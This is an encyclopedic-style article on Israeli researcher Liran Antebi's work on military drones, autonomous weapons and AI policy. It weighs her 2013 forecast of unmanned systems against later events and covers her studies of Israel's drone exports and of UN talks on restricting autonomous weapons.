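# Liran Antebi's research on military robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence in Israel

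## Antebi's career and the terms used in the research

Liran Antebi is an Israeli researcher who studies military drones, robots, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), and their consequences for Israel's national security. She worked for more than a decade at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute in Tel Aviv, and has since moved to Tel Aviv University and private industry. Her main works are an expert forecast of unmanned military systems, studies of Israel's drone trade and of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and a 2021 memorandum on Israeli AI policy. Much of this work leads to recommendations for the Israeli government and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF).

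### The Institute for National Security Studies

INSS was founded in 2006, when it incorporated an older research center, the Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. At the front of Antebi's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2021), the institute describes itself as non-partisan and says it wants to reach Israeli decision makers, the defense establishment, people who shape public opinion, academics in Israel and abroad, and the general public. It also states that the opinions in the publication are the author's alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the institute, its staff or its supporters. The recommendations in Antebi's INSS papers are therefore Antebi's own advice, not the policy of INSS or the government.

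The institute nevertheless has close ties to the people it advises. INSS's *Vision and Mission* describes a staff of academics, strategists and practitioners from government, the military and the diplomatic corps, who design policy options for the state and the private sector. The homeland-security news site iHLS covered an INSS event on unmanned systems in *INSS: The Future of Unmanned Systems*. Uzi Eilam, a retired brigadier general who had headed research and development at the Defense Ministry, opened the event as a senior INSS researcher, and Dan Halutz, a former air force commander, also spoke. Such people know things about the military that outsiders do not, but they are often writing about institutions where they made their careers.

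INSS now calls itself the "most influential research institute shaping Israel's national security policy," but evidence of that influence would have to come from the decisions of governments and armies.

### From the air force to INSS

Antebi was an officer in the Israeli Air Force before turning to research. The Israeli press agency TPS reported in *Liran Antebi* (2017) that she held the rank of major and began her reserve service in 2004. She earned all three of her degrees at Tel Aviv University. Utopia Fest's *Liran Antebi*, a short biography written while she was a doctoral candidate, lists a bachelor's degree in political science and a master's in diplomacy and security studies.

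Antebi's doctoral thesis, *Robots Warriors in the Service of Democracy*, is about how military robots affect democracies' use of force in asymmetric conflicts. These are conflicts between sides of very unequal strength, typically a state's army and an armed group such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. Elected governments answer to voters for the deaths of soldiers, so sending robots in soldiers' place lowers the political risk of fighting. This might let a government fight more carefully, or make it more willing to fight at all.

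INSS set up a program on technology forecasting in 2012, while Antebi was still working on a doctorate. The program's premise, as Zacks and Antebi (2014) stated it in *Technology Forecasting and Policy Implications*, was that policymakers can and must use forecasts of what technology will be able to do twenty years ahead. They wrote that neither the government nor the defense establishment had yet recognized such forecasting as a tool for making policy. The program's expert forecast of unmanned systems was Antebi's first large project.

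Accounts of her role in the program differ slightly. Utopia Fest called her its manager and TPS its coordinator, while iHLS named Yoav Zacks as the program's director and Antebi as the research director. She worked in a team, and several people share credit for the forecast.

She later directed the institute's Advanced Technologies and National Security Program. Shortly before Israel's seventieth anniversary in 2018, The Jerusalem Post reported that most of her writing concerned unmanned systems. The 2021 memorandum widened the subject to AI as a whole. She also worked with an international panel of experts on autonomous weapons.

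### Later posts and a commercial interest

Antebi most likely left her position at INSS between mid-August 2024 and early January 2025. On August 14, 2024, Ariel Levy still introduced her as an INSS researcher in *The Drone Threat Is Growing*, a Hebrew interview for the news site Davar. By early January, *Space has become the most important battlefield in regional wars*, an interview in the Israeli business daily Calcalist, described her as a senior research fellow at Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security and did not mention INSS. Tel Aviv University's *Researchers* page lists her as a senior visiting researcher at the Workshop and gives the INSS directorship as a past post. She could have kept a looser tie to INSS, but a newspaper that calls her an INSS researcher after the move may be using an old label.

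The university also lists consultancy for the Israeli Ministry of Economy and advice to technology startups, without giving dates for either.

By September 2025, Antebi was both vice president of strategy at Shifters AI and a senior researcher at Tel Aviv University, according to Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, a report from an AI conference. Calcalist's *Liran Antebi* index dates the report to September 8, 2025. Shifters develops four-legged ground robots, and the software that runs them, for armies and for civilian work such as inspecting infrastructure. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Shifters*, two founders started the company in 2023, and by June 2026 it had raised $15 million, including $10.2 million in its latest round.

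This post gives her a commercial interest, which bears on how to read her recent statements. At the 2025 conference, Antebi said that ground robots were still rare on battlefields but that this was about to change, because ground forces were eager for the technology and robots were becoming much more capable. The forecast may well prove right, but her employer stands to gain if armies believe it. This concern does not apply to her older research, since Shifters did not exist when she wrote the 2021 memorandum. Her advice to other startups is harder to judge, because the university does not name the companies or give the years.

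### Robots, autonomy and the human in the loop

At the INSS event on the forecast, Antebi defined a robot as a man-made machine that senses, thinks and acts. One of her examples was the robot then exploring Mars. Such a rover's cameras capture the ground ahead, its software plans a path between the rocks, and its motors drive the wheels along that path. "Thinking" in this definition means only processing what the machine senses and selecting an action, which doesn't require consciousness.

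"Unmanned system" is a wider term that covers any vehicle or machine with no person aboard. A drone that a pilot steers by radio throughout its flight is unmanned, although it has very little autonomy.

Antebi used four degrees of autonomy to describe the range between such a drone and a machine that needs no human. They differ in how much the human operator does. A robot that patrols a border fence can illustrate them.

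| Degree of autonomy | What the operator does | The robot at the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-controlled | Steers each movement | A soldier drives it with a joystick |
| Operator-directed | Sets the task and leaves the steps to the machine | A soldier marks a point on a map, and the robot finds its way there |
| Operator-supervised | Watches and steps in when necessary | The robot plans its own patrol, and a soldier at a screen can stop it |
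| Fully autonomous | Nothing after the start | The robot patrols and reacts to an intruder without contacting anyone |

A machine can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks, so asking whether a weapon is "autonomous" is of little use without specifying the task. Shifters, for example, advertises "supervised autonomy" for its robots, which move through difficult ground under human oversight, but a person operates the armed versions. In the 2021 memorandum, Antebi used the term *autonomous weapon system* only for a weapon that can locate, identify and attack a target without human involvement. A drone that flies itself but waits for permission to fire falls outside that definition.

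People in the field use *human in the loop* to mean that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. Supervision is a weaker safeguard, since the machine goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn*, an article about Israel's use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran, includes an example of a human in the loop. Shuki Yehuda, an executive at the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, described a process in which drones and a command system detect an enemy truck and then prompt the operator to decide whether to strike it. Yehuda said the whole process takes less than a minute.

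The operator in that example makes the final decision, but may not make it carefully. That depends largely on how many seconds the operator has and whether they can check the identification against anything other than the system's own data. Yehuda, whose company makes the equipment, described speed as an advantage, but it also leaves the operator less time to question the identification.

In the interview for Calcalist's forecasts conference, Antebi expected that "Humans will define the objectives, and machines will execute the tasks." This statement fits several of the four degrees, because a person who defines an objective might still approve every strike or might approve none of them after launch. In the same interview, she asked who would be accountable if an autonomous drone unintentionally harmed civilians.

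At the earlier INSS event, Antebi told the audience that the Pentagon had ordered that only humans would decide when robots kill. This simplified the US Defense Department's directive of November 2012, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human in the loop for every shot.

### The four pillars of Israel's security concept

Antebi's arguments about what Israel should build or buy refer to a set of ideas that Israeli planners have used for decades. Antebi, in *Artificial Intelligence, National Security in Israel, and the IDF Strategy*, a chapter of the memorandum, names four pillars:

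- *Deterrence* means convincing enemies that an attack would cost them too much.
- *Early warning* means learning of an attack soon enough to prepare for it, for instance by calling up reserve soldiers.
- *Decisive defeat* means beating the enemy clearly once a war has begun.
- *Defense* means protecting the population and territory under attack, for instance by shooting down rockets.

Defense is the latest of the four. Israel added it over the years, while the threat of terrorism and rocket fire against its towns was growing.

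No Israeli government or parliament has approved these principles in an official document. Antebi writes that the closest equivalent is the report of a committee led by the politician Dan Meridor, which presented its conclusions in 2006. Defense Minister Shaul Mofaz adopted the report and the state carried out parts of it, but the cabinet never approved it and much of the text remains secret. An author who appeals to the security concept is therefore relying on a widely shared understanding, and people can disagree about what it requires.

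Antebi argues that AI could strengthen all four pillars, but in the chapter she gives specific examples for only two. For defense, she cites air defense systems that already use AI, and for early warning, the extensive use of AI in military intelligence. For deterrence and decisive defeat, she makes only the general argument that technological superiority helps every kind of military effort.

Later events best support the example of air defense. By March 2026, Ynetnews reported, Israel's system drew on data from roughly 60,000 flight paths of missiles and drones to send the public earlier and more precise alerts. The pillar, however, calls for intelligence that an enemy is preparing for war. The IDF was already using AI in its intelligence work before Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, but these tools did not provide that warning, and the attack took Israel by surprise.

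The chapter also defines national security broadly, to include military strength, Israel's international standing, its economy, the government's ability to make and carry out decisions, and the strength of civil society. This is why a memorandum on security covers exports, budgets and training at such length. Antebi's term *power multiplier* is also based on this definition. It means a technology that makes a country's existing forces or industries more effective. Israel has long experience with drones, for example, so she expects it to gain more from building AI into drones than from starting in a field new to the country.

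### The kinds of evidence in this work

Antebi's conclusions rest on several kinds of evidence and deserve different degrees of confidence. A survey of experts, like the one behind the forecast, shows what they expected at the time. Experts can agree on a prediction and still be wrong, and those who work on a technology may overestimate how fast it will spread. A forecast with dates is still useful because later readers can compare it with what happened.

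Export figures and UN meeting records provide stronger evidence for statements about the past. They can show what countries sold and what positions their diplomats took, but the motives behind a sale or a vote are mostly a matter of interpretation.

*Advanced Technologies* (Antebi, 2024), a Hebrew chapter, draws lessons from the ongoing war in Ukraine. It treats the fighting as a testing ground for drones, other unmanned systems, AI and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A war shows how equipment performs against an enemy trying to defeat it, which a survey cannot do. But Russia and Ukraine are relatively advanced states supported by other powers, so lessons from their war may not carry over to Israel's conflicts with armed groups. Both armies also have reasons to exaggerate their successes.

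Some of the figures in her public talks come from the military. At the 2025 conference she cited the IDF's disclosure that it had produced 200 "quality targets" in 12 days during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, work that had once taken a year. The figure is evidence that the IDF produced targets faster, but judging whether they were correct would require knowing what the IDF found when it struck them and how many civilians were there.

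Antebi worked with a committee of experts on the 2021 memorandum, which combines published research with their judgment. It can show which problems well-placed Israelis saw in AI policy and why they preferred certain remedies. If the government later adopts a similar measure, the resemblance alone does not prove that the memorandum led to it, because other advisers were making proposals in the same years.

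## The 2013 expert forecast of unmanned military systems in 2033

The twenty-year forecast that Zacks and Antebi produced at INSS covered how armies would use unmanned systems in 2033 and how Israel should prepare. Experts first estimated what the machines would be able to do, and a group of professionals then used the results to propose and rank steps for the state. The team presented its findings at an INSS conference in December 2013, and INSS dates the summary by Zacks and Antebi to December 2014. According to *Developing robots for warfare*, a report in the newspaper Globes from the week of the conference, the futurist David Passig and Ofer Morgenshtern of the company Future Code also had leading roles.

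Zacks and Antebi chose unmanned systems to demonstrate technology forecasting because armies were developing, buying and using more of them. They started from the premise that use in Israel would increase sharply, whether the country prepared for it or events forced it to adopt them. The experts estimated how capable the machines would become and proposed ways to deal with them.

### One round of estimates

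The experts first assessed how fast and in what direction a set of central technologies would develop over the following twenty years. Globes lists artificial intelligence, communication, energy sources, survivability and information security among the technologies in the study. The experts compared the machines of 2013 with the home computers of the 1980s. Israel already had unmanned vehicles on its borders and unmanned boats in its navy, but the researchers considered them far less capable than drones. For example, they were poor at finding explosives in open ground and working in cities.

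Zacks and Antebi questioned their experts anonymously, as in a Delphi survey, but only once. They left out the method's main feature, which is to show the experts how the group answered and ask them again. This protected the experts from drifting towards the majority view, but it also meant that nobody could correct a misunderstanding or learn from a better-informed colleague. An engineer who knew that batteries were improving slowly, for example, could not explain this to experts who had not considered batteries. Agreement among the experts therefore shows only that many started with the same expectation.

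Most of the experts were optimistic. Three quarters expected self-healing materials by 2028, and 72 percent expected unmanned systems to be able to camouflage themselves fully in daylight by the same year. Two thirds believed some machines would be able to change shape to suit a mission.

Such percentages can look more precise than they are. Globes reported that 30 experts took part in the study as a whole, and in a group of that size one changed answer moves a result by more than three points. Zacks and Antebi warned that the demonstration had weaknesses because of "its small size and the relatively short time allotted to it." They called for further and deeper study, but they also wrote that Israel needed to change its management of unmanned systems immediately, which is a strong recommendation to base on a small demonstration.

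### From a swarm of 200 machines to a policy

Globes reported that the experts expected swarms of 200 machines, of 50 different kinds, to work together effectively and reliably by 2033, with practically no human involvement. The variety is as demanding as the number, because a swarm that mixes aircraft, ground vehicles and boats can't run the same software on every machine, as identical drones can. It needs a common way to share positions, describe what each machine has detected and divide the work.

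Zacks and Antebi drew a much more modest conclusion from this, that unmanned systems will usually work in groups, some of which will be swarms. This would still hold if the largest reliable swarm in 2033 had 40 machines. The team carried it into the policy stage along with two other conclusions, that autonomous systems would be able to plan almost any tactical military task and that unmanned systems would be able to carry out almost any of them.

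The word "tactical" limits the forecast to tasks such as searching a building or patrolling a road, and excludes decisions such as whether to invade a country. Globes dropped the word and wrote of "almost any military operation," which makes the forecast sound much broader.

Several of the later recommendations address problems that large groups of machines would create. The participants wanted communications protocols that would let Israel's unmanned systems operate alongside those of other armies, a data infrastructure able to store and analyze everything the machines collect, and a plan for protecting the machines. The summary does not link specific recommendations to survey answers, so the connection between them is inferred from their subject matter. None of this advice depends on the figure of 200, so it could still be sound if that forecast proved wrong.

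Antebi told Globes that in two decades unmanned systems would be capable of 70 to 80 percent of "classic military tasks," after a long and gradual process. The figure was her own judgment, not a survey result, and it is hard to test without a list of the tasks. If a reconnaissance flight and the capture of a town each count as one task, the percentage is a poor guide to how many soldiers an army needs.

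### Twenty recommendations and the authors' additions

For the second stage, the team used an Imen-Delphi, a method for working out how to reach a desired future. About 25 professionals from fields relevant to public policy took part online. They asked questions, answered one another's, and then rated the answers and explained their ratings. The 20 highest-rated proposals became the study's direct recommendations, in the participants' own wording.

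Zacks and Antebi separated these from five "interpretative recommendations", which they wrote themselves based on the general direction of the discussion, and from some possible long-term trends, which they described as subjects for future research. Some of the study's boldest ideas are not among the 20 that the group ranked highest.

The call for a national guiding body is one of these. The nearest direct recommendation is for a technology roadmap to steer research and development. Zacks and Antebi went further and proposed two institutions. A civilian administration would have budgetary and regulatory powers and handle research, standards, legislation, industry and foreign cooperation. A military body would plan procurement, personnel, training and combat concepts. They argued that unmanned systems in Israel were developing from the bottom up, without a comprehensive policy, and that political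 leaders acted as if they were unaware of the field's potential. Antebi complained to Globes that companies routinely forecast technology before developing a product, while countries do not.

The war in Ukraine is an argument against too much central direction. *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, a paper from the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), attributes Ukraine's progress with drones to thousands of small experiments at the front, which produce lessons faster than traditional procurement. A central body probably cannot predict well which drone will survive next month's jamming, but it is better placed to set common standards, legal rules and long-term budgets, which no battalion can do for itself.

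Israel eventually created something close to the military half of the proposal. In September 2026, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said he had signed an order the week before to establish a new IDF branch, according to the Russian-language news site NEWSru Israel. The "AI and autonomous warfare branch" will oversee the deployment of robotic systems in the air, on land and at sea, according to *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026). The order came almost thirteen years after the INSS conference. Three years of war are enough to explain it, so the similarity is weak evidence that the study had any influence.

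One direct recommendation was to keep a core of manned forces even when unmanned systems are in wide use. Another, in tension with the first, was to pay for unmanned systems by cutting the budgets of manned ones. An army can do both only if it knows which manned units it can spare, and when. Zacks and Antebi suggested that spending on reserve training, manned aircraft, armored vehicles and ships could shrink considerably. Making such cuts too early would be dangerous. If Israel had cut its reserves deeply in the 2010s, it would have entered the war of 2023 with fewer trained soldiers and with robots that could not yet replace them.

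The advice on enemy drones has held up better. The participants recommended a policy, a combat doctrine and the means to deal with the unmanned systems of hostile states and organizations, as well as investment in electronic warfare and cyber defense. According to JISS, small improvised drones disrupted Israel's defenses, damaged surveillance equipment and helped the ground invasion on October 7, 2023. Israel has since sped up its work on detecting, jamming and shooting down small drones.

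The problem remained open three years later. In late November 2026, the Israel Ministry of Defense announced on its website a joint trial with the United States of 20 systems for intercepting drones. Cost is a large part of the problem, since an army cannot keep firing expensive missiles at drones that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars each. Israel's own systems also need protection. In *Cyber Threats to Unmanned Defense Systems*, Dahan and colleagues (2026), all auditors at the State Comptroller's office, proposed an updated framework for checking how well the defense establishment guards its unmanned systems against cyberattack.

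The participants also wanted Israel to help write international treaties restricting unmanned systems, so that it could influence the rules and protect its own security and exports. Zacks and Antebi added that Israeli law was not ready for machines with broad freedom to make decisions, and advised starting with less controversial uses such as intelligence and logistics.

### Forecasts that events have borne out

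The broadest prediction, that unmanned systems would become a normal part of war, has come true well before 2033. Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) quotes Yaron Sarig, who heads the ministry's program office for AI and autonomy, as saying that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems," from drone swarms to ground robots. Sarig gave no breakdown and was speaking at a technology summit that the ministry led. A small drone that holds its position automatically and a vehicle that finds its own way through a ruined street might both count as autonomous, although they differ greatly in what they can do without a person.

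The evidence on ground robots is more specific. The Panda is an unmanned version of the heavy D9 bulldozer. In ynet's *Bots over boots*, a report from a defense conference in early 2026, Zvika Yarom, manager of the land systems division at the Israeli company Elta Systems, said the Panda had accumulated "countless combat hours." Yarom added that people had worried about using such machines next to soldiers but found that it worked. As an industry executive, Yarom has an interest in presenting the technology as a success.

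The IDF's own accounts are consistent with this. In The Jerusalem Post's *Robots being used to reduce risks to soldiers in combat*, Zamir said that the army often used robots in battle to reduce the danger to troops. The army had also discussed sending special robots ahead of soldiers into tunnels and homes that might be booby-trapped. By November 2026, the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva was describing an IDF robotics unit that could demolish buildings, kill militants and scan enemy territory from kilometers behind the front. This is real progress in two areas, cities and explosives, that the researchers named in 2013 as weak points of ground robots.

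However, a person remotely operates the robotic armored carrier that Arutz Sheva showed. The carrier keeps its crew out of danger but still relies on human control, so it provides little evidence for or against the forecast of machines that plan and act by themselves.

Antebi made a similar distinction at the conference that ynet covered, saying that autonomous tools did not yet fully replace humans. "They assist, they go ahead, but as support," she said. She also argued that armies needed ground systems that were more autonomous and intuitive to reduce the risk to human life.

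According to Antebi, the war in Ukraine shows why armies want more autonomy. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, and a drone that needs constant instructions becomes useless when it loses contact with its pilot. A drone that can navigate and complete part of its task alone depends less on the link. Armies may therefore adopt autonomy even if they would have preferred to keep a person in control.

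Antebi's 2024 chapter on the war in Ukraine is subtitled "a lot, fast and not only military," which describes a different kind of progress from the one in the survey. Many of the survey's most striking predictions concern sophisticated machines that can heal themselves, hide or change shape. In Ukraine, large numbers of cheap drones have had a greater effect. Many are built to be lost, and self-healing materials would not help those that destroy themselves on their first attack.

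Israel also seems to have adopted ground robots mostly by reacting to events, which Zacks and Antebi had hoped to avoid. The study's opening assumption had set out that path and the alternative of preparing ahead. Elta had been developing autonomous ground vehicles for 15 years, Yarom said, but the wars in Gaza and Ukraine turned them from an upgrade into an operational need.

### Forecasts that events have contradicted

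Zacks and Antebi suggested that tactical surprise could become harder to achieve. Constant surveillance would gather more information, computers would analyze it quickly, and leaders could react in time. As governments and armed groups came to understand this, they would have less reason to attempt a surprise attack.

Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023 is a severe counterexample to this argument. Israel's surveillance plainly did not deter Hamas, and the attack surprised Israel at one of the most closely watched borders in the world. The argument depended on the sensors, the analysts and the people who give orders all performing as needed. It also treated unmanned systems mainly as a source of warning, but Hamas used drones to damage some of the sensors, which weakened Israel's surveillance.

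The paper says only that surprise "could decline." One attack does not rule out an overall decline, but it does show that a country should not rely on this trend for its safety, least of all when deciding how many soldiers to keep near a border.

In the same list of trends, Zacks and Antebi raised the possibility that unmanned systems would weaken the state's monopoly on the use of force. This prediction fits October 7 well, when cheap drones gave an armed group abilities that had once required an air force. The two predictions are in tension, however, because groups with such tools have more ways to achieve surprise.

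Zacks and Antebi made a firmer prediction about reservists, writing that a large unmanned arsenal would "probably" reduce the demand for combat soldiers, especially in the reserves, and could even end the era of the reserve army. So far the opposite has happened. The IDF called up about 300,000 reservists within days of the October 7 attack and has kept calling people back for further tours. Israel fielded robots in unprecedented numbers during the same period, but it still needed soldiers to hold ground, search buildings and guard several borders at once.

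The researchers told Globes that the investment in robots would pay for itself over time, partly by reducing or abolishing reserve duty. Those savings have not appeared, and Israel has had to pay for both the robots and the reservists. Defenders of the forecast could fairly say that its final outcome remains open, because the deadline is 2033 and the robots are still too few and too limited.

A related prediction was that the temptation to start full military campaigns would fall. In December 2026, the Defense Ministry's director general, Amir Baram, spoke of "these three years of war," according to the Arabic-language newspaper Al-Manar. Those wars had many causes, but the spread of unmanned systems did not prevent them.

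### Forecasts that are not yet due

The forecast of a swarm of 200 machines runs to 2033. Reports of Israeli "drone swarms" are already common, and i24NEWS's *IDF 2.0* (2026) places them in the alleyways where soldiers fight, but the term is used for very different things. JISS reserves it for machines that share information, divide tasks, exchange roles and carry on after losing some of their number. Many drones flying at once, each with its own pilot, do not meet that definition. JISS also advises Israel to establish an independent swarm capability on land, at sea and in the air, which suggests that it considered the existing capability insufficient.

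Control by a single operator is an earlier step towards such swarms. In early 2026, Yarom still described it as the next stage, in which a system recommends actions for several vehicles and the operator approves them. NEWSru Israel reported that by September, FUSE, an Elbit Systems company, had presented a product line that could let one person direct a swarm of drones and robots. The launch does not show that the system works in combat, and the system still needs an operator, whereas the 2013 forecast was of swarms with almost no operator involvement.

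The experts predicted self-healing materials and daylight camouflage by 2028. Antebi's estimate that robots would perform 70 to 80 percent of military tasks was for a later date. She told Globes that international agreements might ban fully autonomous armed machines by then. She also expected people to keep some tasks, probably including fighting in cities, for moral reasons, even if robots could perform them accurately.

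Baram expects the larger change to come slightly later than the study forecast. At a conference at Tel Aviv University on December 2, 2026, he said that robots might lead all wars within ten years, or by 2036.

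## Studies of Israel's drone trade and of the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Antebi's studies of the drone trade and of arms control draw on published records, such as newspaper reports of sales, statements by diplomats, and other researchers' counts of weapons. The two subjects overlap because Israel sells some of the weapons that the UN talks could restrict.

### Israel's drones in war and trade

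Israel began using drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), for photography in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Antebi's *Global Changes in the Proliferation of Armed UAVs* (2018), an article in an INSS journal. In *Who Will Stop the Robots?* (2013), however, Antebi dated the first operational use to the 1970s, as the historian Tal Tovy does in *Defending the Sky*. In 1982, at the start of the First Lebanon War, Israel used drones for deception and intelligence in an operation against Syrian air defenses.

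Antebi treats the 2006 war against Hezbollah as the turning point. Israeli drones flew about 15,000 hours in that war, compared with about 12,000 for manned combat aircraft, the first time that drones had flown more. Israel also kept drones over the battlefield throughout the fighting. Flight hours are a measure of presence and little guide to results, however, because a drone that circles all night adds more hours than a jet that drops a bomb and flies home. Antebi wrote in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Asymmetric Warfare* (2017) that Hezbollah had drones too, but that its few attempts to attack Israel with explosive ones failed.

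Israel was also the world's leading drone exporter from 2005 to 2013, with sales that Antebi put at $4.62 billion. That total comes from a May 2013 newspaper report, so it can't cover all of 2013. At one point drones made up about a tenth of Israel's defense exports. This income matters to the IDF as well as to the companies, because the Israeli market alone is too small to sustain the country's arms industry.

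Drones also gave Israel bargaining power. It agreed to sell them to Russia, with no objection from the United States, and expected Russia in return not to sell Iran the S-300, a long-range air defense system. Russia suspended the sale to Iran in 2010 but delivered the missiles in 2016. The drone deal may have contributed to the delay, but its effect is hard to isolate because the UN Security Council also tightened its sanctions on Iran in 2010.

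### The 2018 warning about the drone market

In the 2018 article, Antebi argued that Israel's lead was at risk. Four years earlier, in *Changing Trends in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, she had described how new manufacturing methods let more countries and companies build drones and sell them to the highest bidder. By 2018 China had approved exports to ten countries, including Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its CH-5 drone cost almost half as much as the American Predator. China also did not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporters to limit sales of missiles and drones. Israel had followed the regime's rules since 1991 but had little influence when its members revised them.

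The United States was considering looser export rules, which would bring another strong competitor into Israel's markets. Iran was supplying drones to Hezbollah and Syria. Antebi gave most attention to armed groups building attack drones from parts on open sale, a threat that export controls barely reduce. Her main example was an attack by 13 improvised drones on two Russian bases in Syria.

She recommended that Israel track drones and their components worldwide, develop cheap defenses and choose its customers carefully. Since Israel could not match Chinese prices, she wanted it to sell its operating experience along with the aircraft. Her model was a deal with Germany in which Israel leased out Heron TP drones for nine years and trained the German crews. She also suggested that the state invest in civilian drones, where she expected most of the market's growth.

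Antebi's article discusses China as a rival exporter and as a source of armed drones for Israel's neighbors, but not as a supplier to the IDF. Yuval Less's July 2026 INSS paper, *From Red to Blue-and-White*, describes how the IDF bought civilian drones from the Chinese companies DJI and Autel, and received more from donors, during the war that began in October 2023. The drones were cheap, available and easy to learn to use. The army disables some of their communication parts and removes memory cards, but officers warned during the war that Hamas had taken control of Chinese drones and located their operators.

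Israel is now trying to replace them. The Israeli company XTEND won a tender for about 5,000 low-cost attack drones, and in April 2026 reports said that the IDF would buy thousands more. *Less* still finds gaps in Israel's capacity for mass production. Antebi's advice to support civilian drone makers therefore looks sound, although in 2018 she justified it by export income rather than by the army's needs. According to *Less*, Antebi contributed to its recommendations, so their agreement with her earlier advice is not independent support for it.

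Hezbollah's attacks in 2026 confirmed the warning about cheap drones. Between March and June, the group increasingly used first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. These drones caused most IDF deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026).

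Antebi had recommended jamming as a cheaper way to counter drones than interceptor missiles. But in most of its recent strikes, Hezbollah used drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, and jammers cannot block signals sent through a cable. The war showed that Israel could not rely on electronic measures alone, though Antebi had also called for better air defenses against drones.

She was more accurate about the scale of the danger, writing that improvised drones rarely have a strategic effect but can do severe psychological damage. The deaths in Lebanon led to strong criticism inside Israel but did not force the army to withdraw. That could change if Hezbollah has time to expand its group of drone operators. It reportedly had at least 90 in southern Lebanon, and new ones need only weeks of training.

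Antebi's fear for Israel's exports is harder to assess. *Compliance by Design V*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, still lists Israel among the world's leading drone exporters. But Antebi did not name Turkey as a competitor, and dozens of countries have since bought Turkey's armed Bayraktar TB2 drone.

### Why Antebi expected limits to fail

The spread of cheap technology is also why Antebi doubts arms control. In the 2013 paper she concluded that limiting unmanned and autonomous systems would be "difficult if not impossible." Between 50 and 80 countries were already developing or using military robots. Such systems keep soldiers out of danger, can be small and precise, and should eventually cost less than manned forces. No government would easily give up these advantages while its rivals kept them.

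She compared autonomy with nuclear technology, which also has civilian uses. Decades of treaties and inspections had not reliably stopped states determined to build nuclear weapons. She expected autonomy to be even harder to contain, because companies develop it for transport, medicine and the home. For example, software that guides a delivery robot around obstacles can help an armed robot do the same.

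*Controlling Robots*, a chapter from April 2014, extends this argument. A nuclear program needs centrifuges and large buildings that inspectors can visit, but a programmer can write or copy software almost anywhere. Antebi therefore thought a ban on military autonomy would achieve little if civilian research stayed unregulated. She still rejected letting every country arm itself in the hope that mutual fear would keep the peace, and called on the UN and the leading states to develop new arms control tools that also covered civilian robotics.

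This argument is stronger against a ban on developing autonomous weapons than against rules on their use. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, yet using it as a weapon is illegal. States could likewise forbid armies to launch machines that choose human targets by themselves, without controlling all the software that might make such machines possible. They would still struggle to check compliance, because two drones that look identical might differ only in their software settings.

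Another obstacle is the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. UN member states began discussing these weapons under the CCW in 2014. Antebi noted in *The UN and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) that UN circles had previously spent years on the legality of targeted killings with remotely operated drones. In *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), she reported that the expert group still had no accepted definition by April 2018.

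The wording of a definition matters for weapons such as Israel's Harop, a loitering munition that can circle in the air, detect the signals of an enemy radar and dive into the source without further instructions. A definition that treats the machine as choosing the target would cover the Harop, but one that treats the commander as choosing it, by sending the weapon to attack radars in that area, might not. Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in an attack that killed seven people. Some observers called them the first victims of a "killer robot," although it is not known whether the weapon was operating autonomously.

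*The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) contains Antebi's most pessimistic judgment, that the probability of an effective international regime was "next to zero." She reasoned that such regimes need the support of most major powers, that these powers did not support limits on autonomous weapons, and that there was no world government to punish countries that broke them. For the first claim, which is historical, she cited her own 2014 chapter. That chapter looks mainly at nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and says little about treaties that succeeded without the major powers.

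She acknowledged that the result carried risks. Opponents of these weapons feared that they would lead to an arms race and be used in ethnic cleansing. She added that desperate buyers could get unreliable versions on a black market, and that leaders might become quicker to start wars if few of their own citizens were at risk. She thought public opinion would still restrain leaders as long as the fighting killed civilians.

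She also expected autonomous weapons to widen the gap between advanced states and armed groups. Hezbollah's campaign in 2026 suggests the opposite, since cheap drones helped it kill soldiers of a far richer army. However, humans piloted those drones, so the campaign tests her prediction only indirectly.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a binding treaty base their case on the existing rules of war. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Both rules require judgment about people and circumstances. A sensor may detect a rifle but fail to recognize that the man holding it is a farmer, or that a fighter is trying to surrender. A commander who learns that a family has entered a building must reconsider the attack, but a machine with no link to its operators might continue it.

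Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) adds that machines lack the human qualities that can keep soldiers from killing civilians. It also warns of a gap in accountability, because a court can't usefully punish a robot, and the commander and the programmer may each say that they did not foresee what it would do. If nobody risks punishment, the law is a weaker deterrent.

Supporters also have a reason to act early, before armies come to depend on the weapons. Sauer (2016) recounts in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter in 2015 warning of an arms race. CCW members set a precedent in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Lasers were a much easier case, though, because armies could give them up without losing much.

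In a 2014 chapter, Antebi replied that people program autonomous systems, and that a well-programmed machine might follow the law more faithfully than a frightened or angry soldier. She added that many battlefields contain no civilians, and that states can legally arm themselves with a weapon unless a specific rule forbids it. She also wrote that the focus on civilian harm was distracting attention from greater dangers, such as software escaping from civilian use or hackers taking over a machine.

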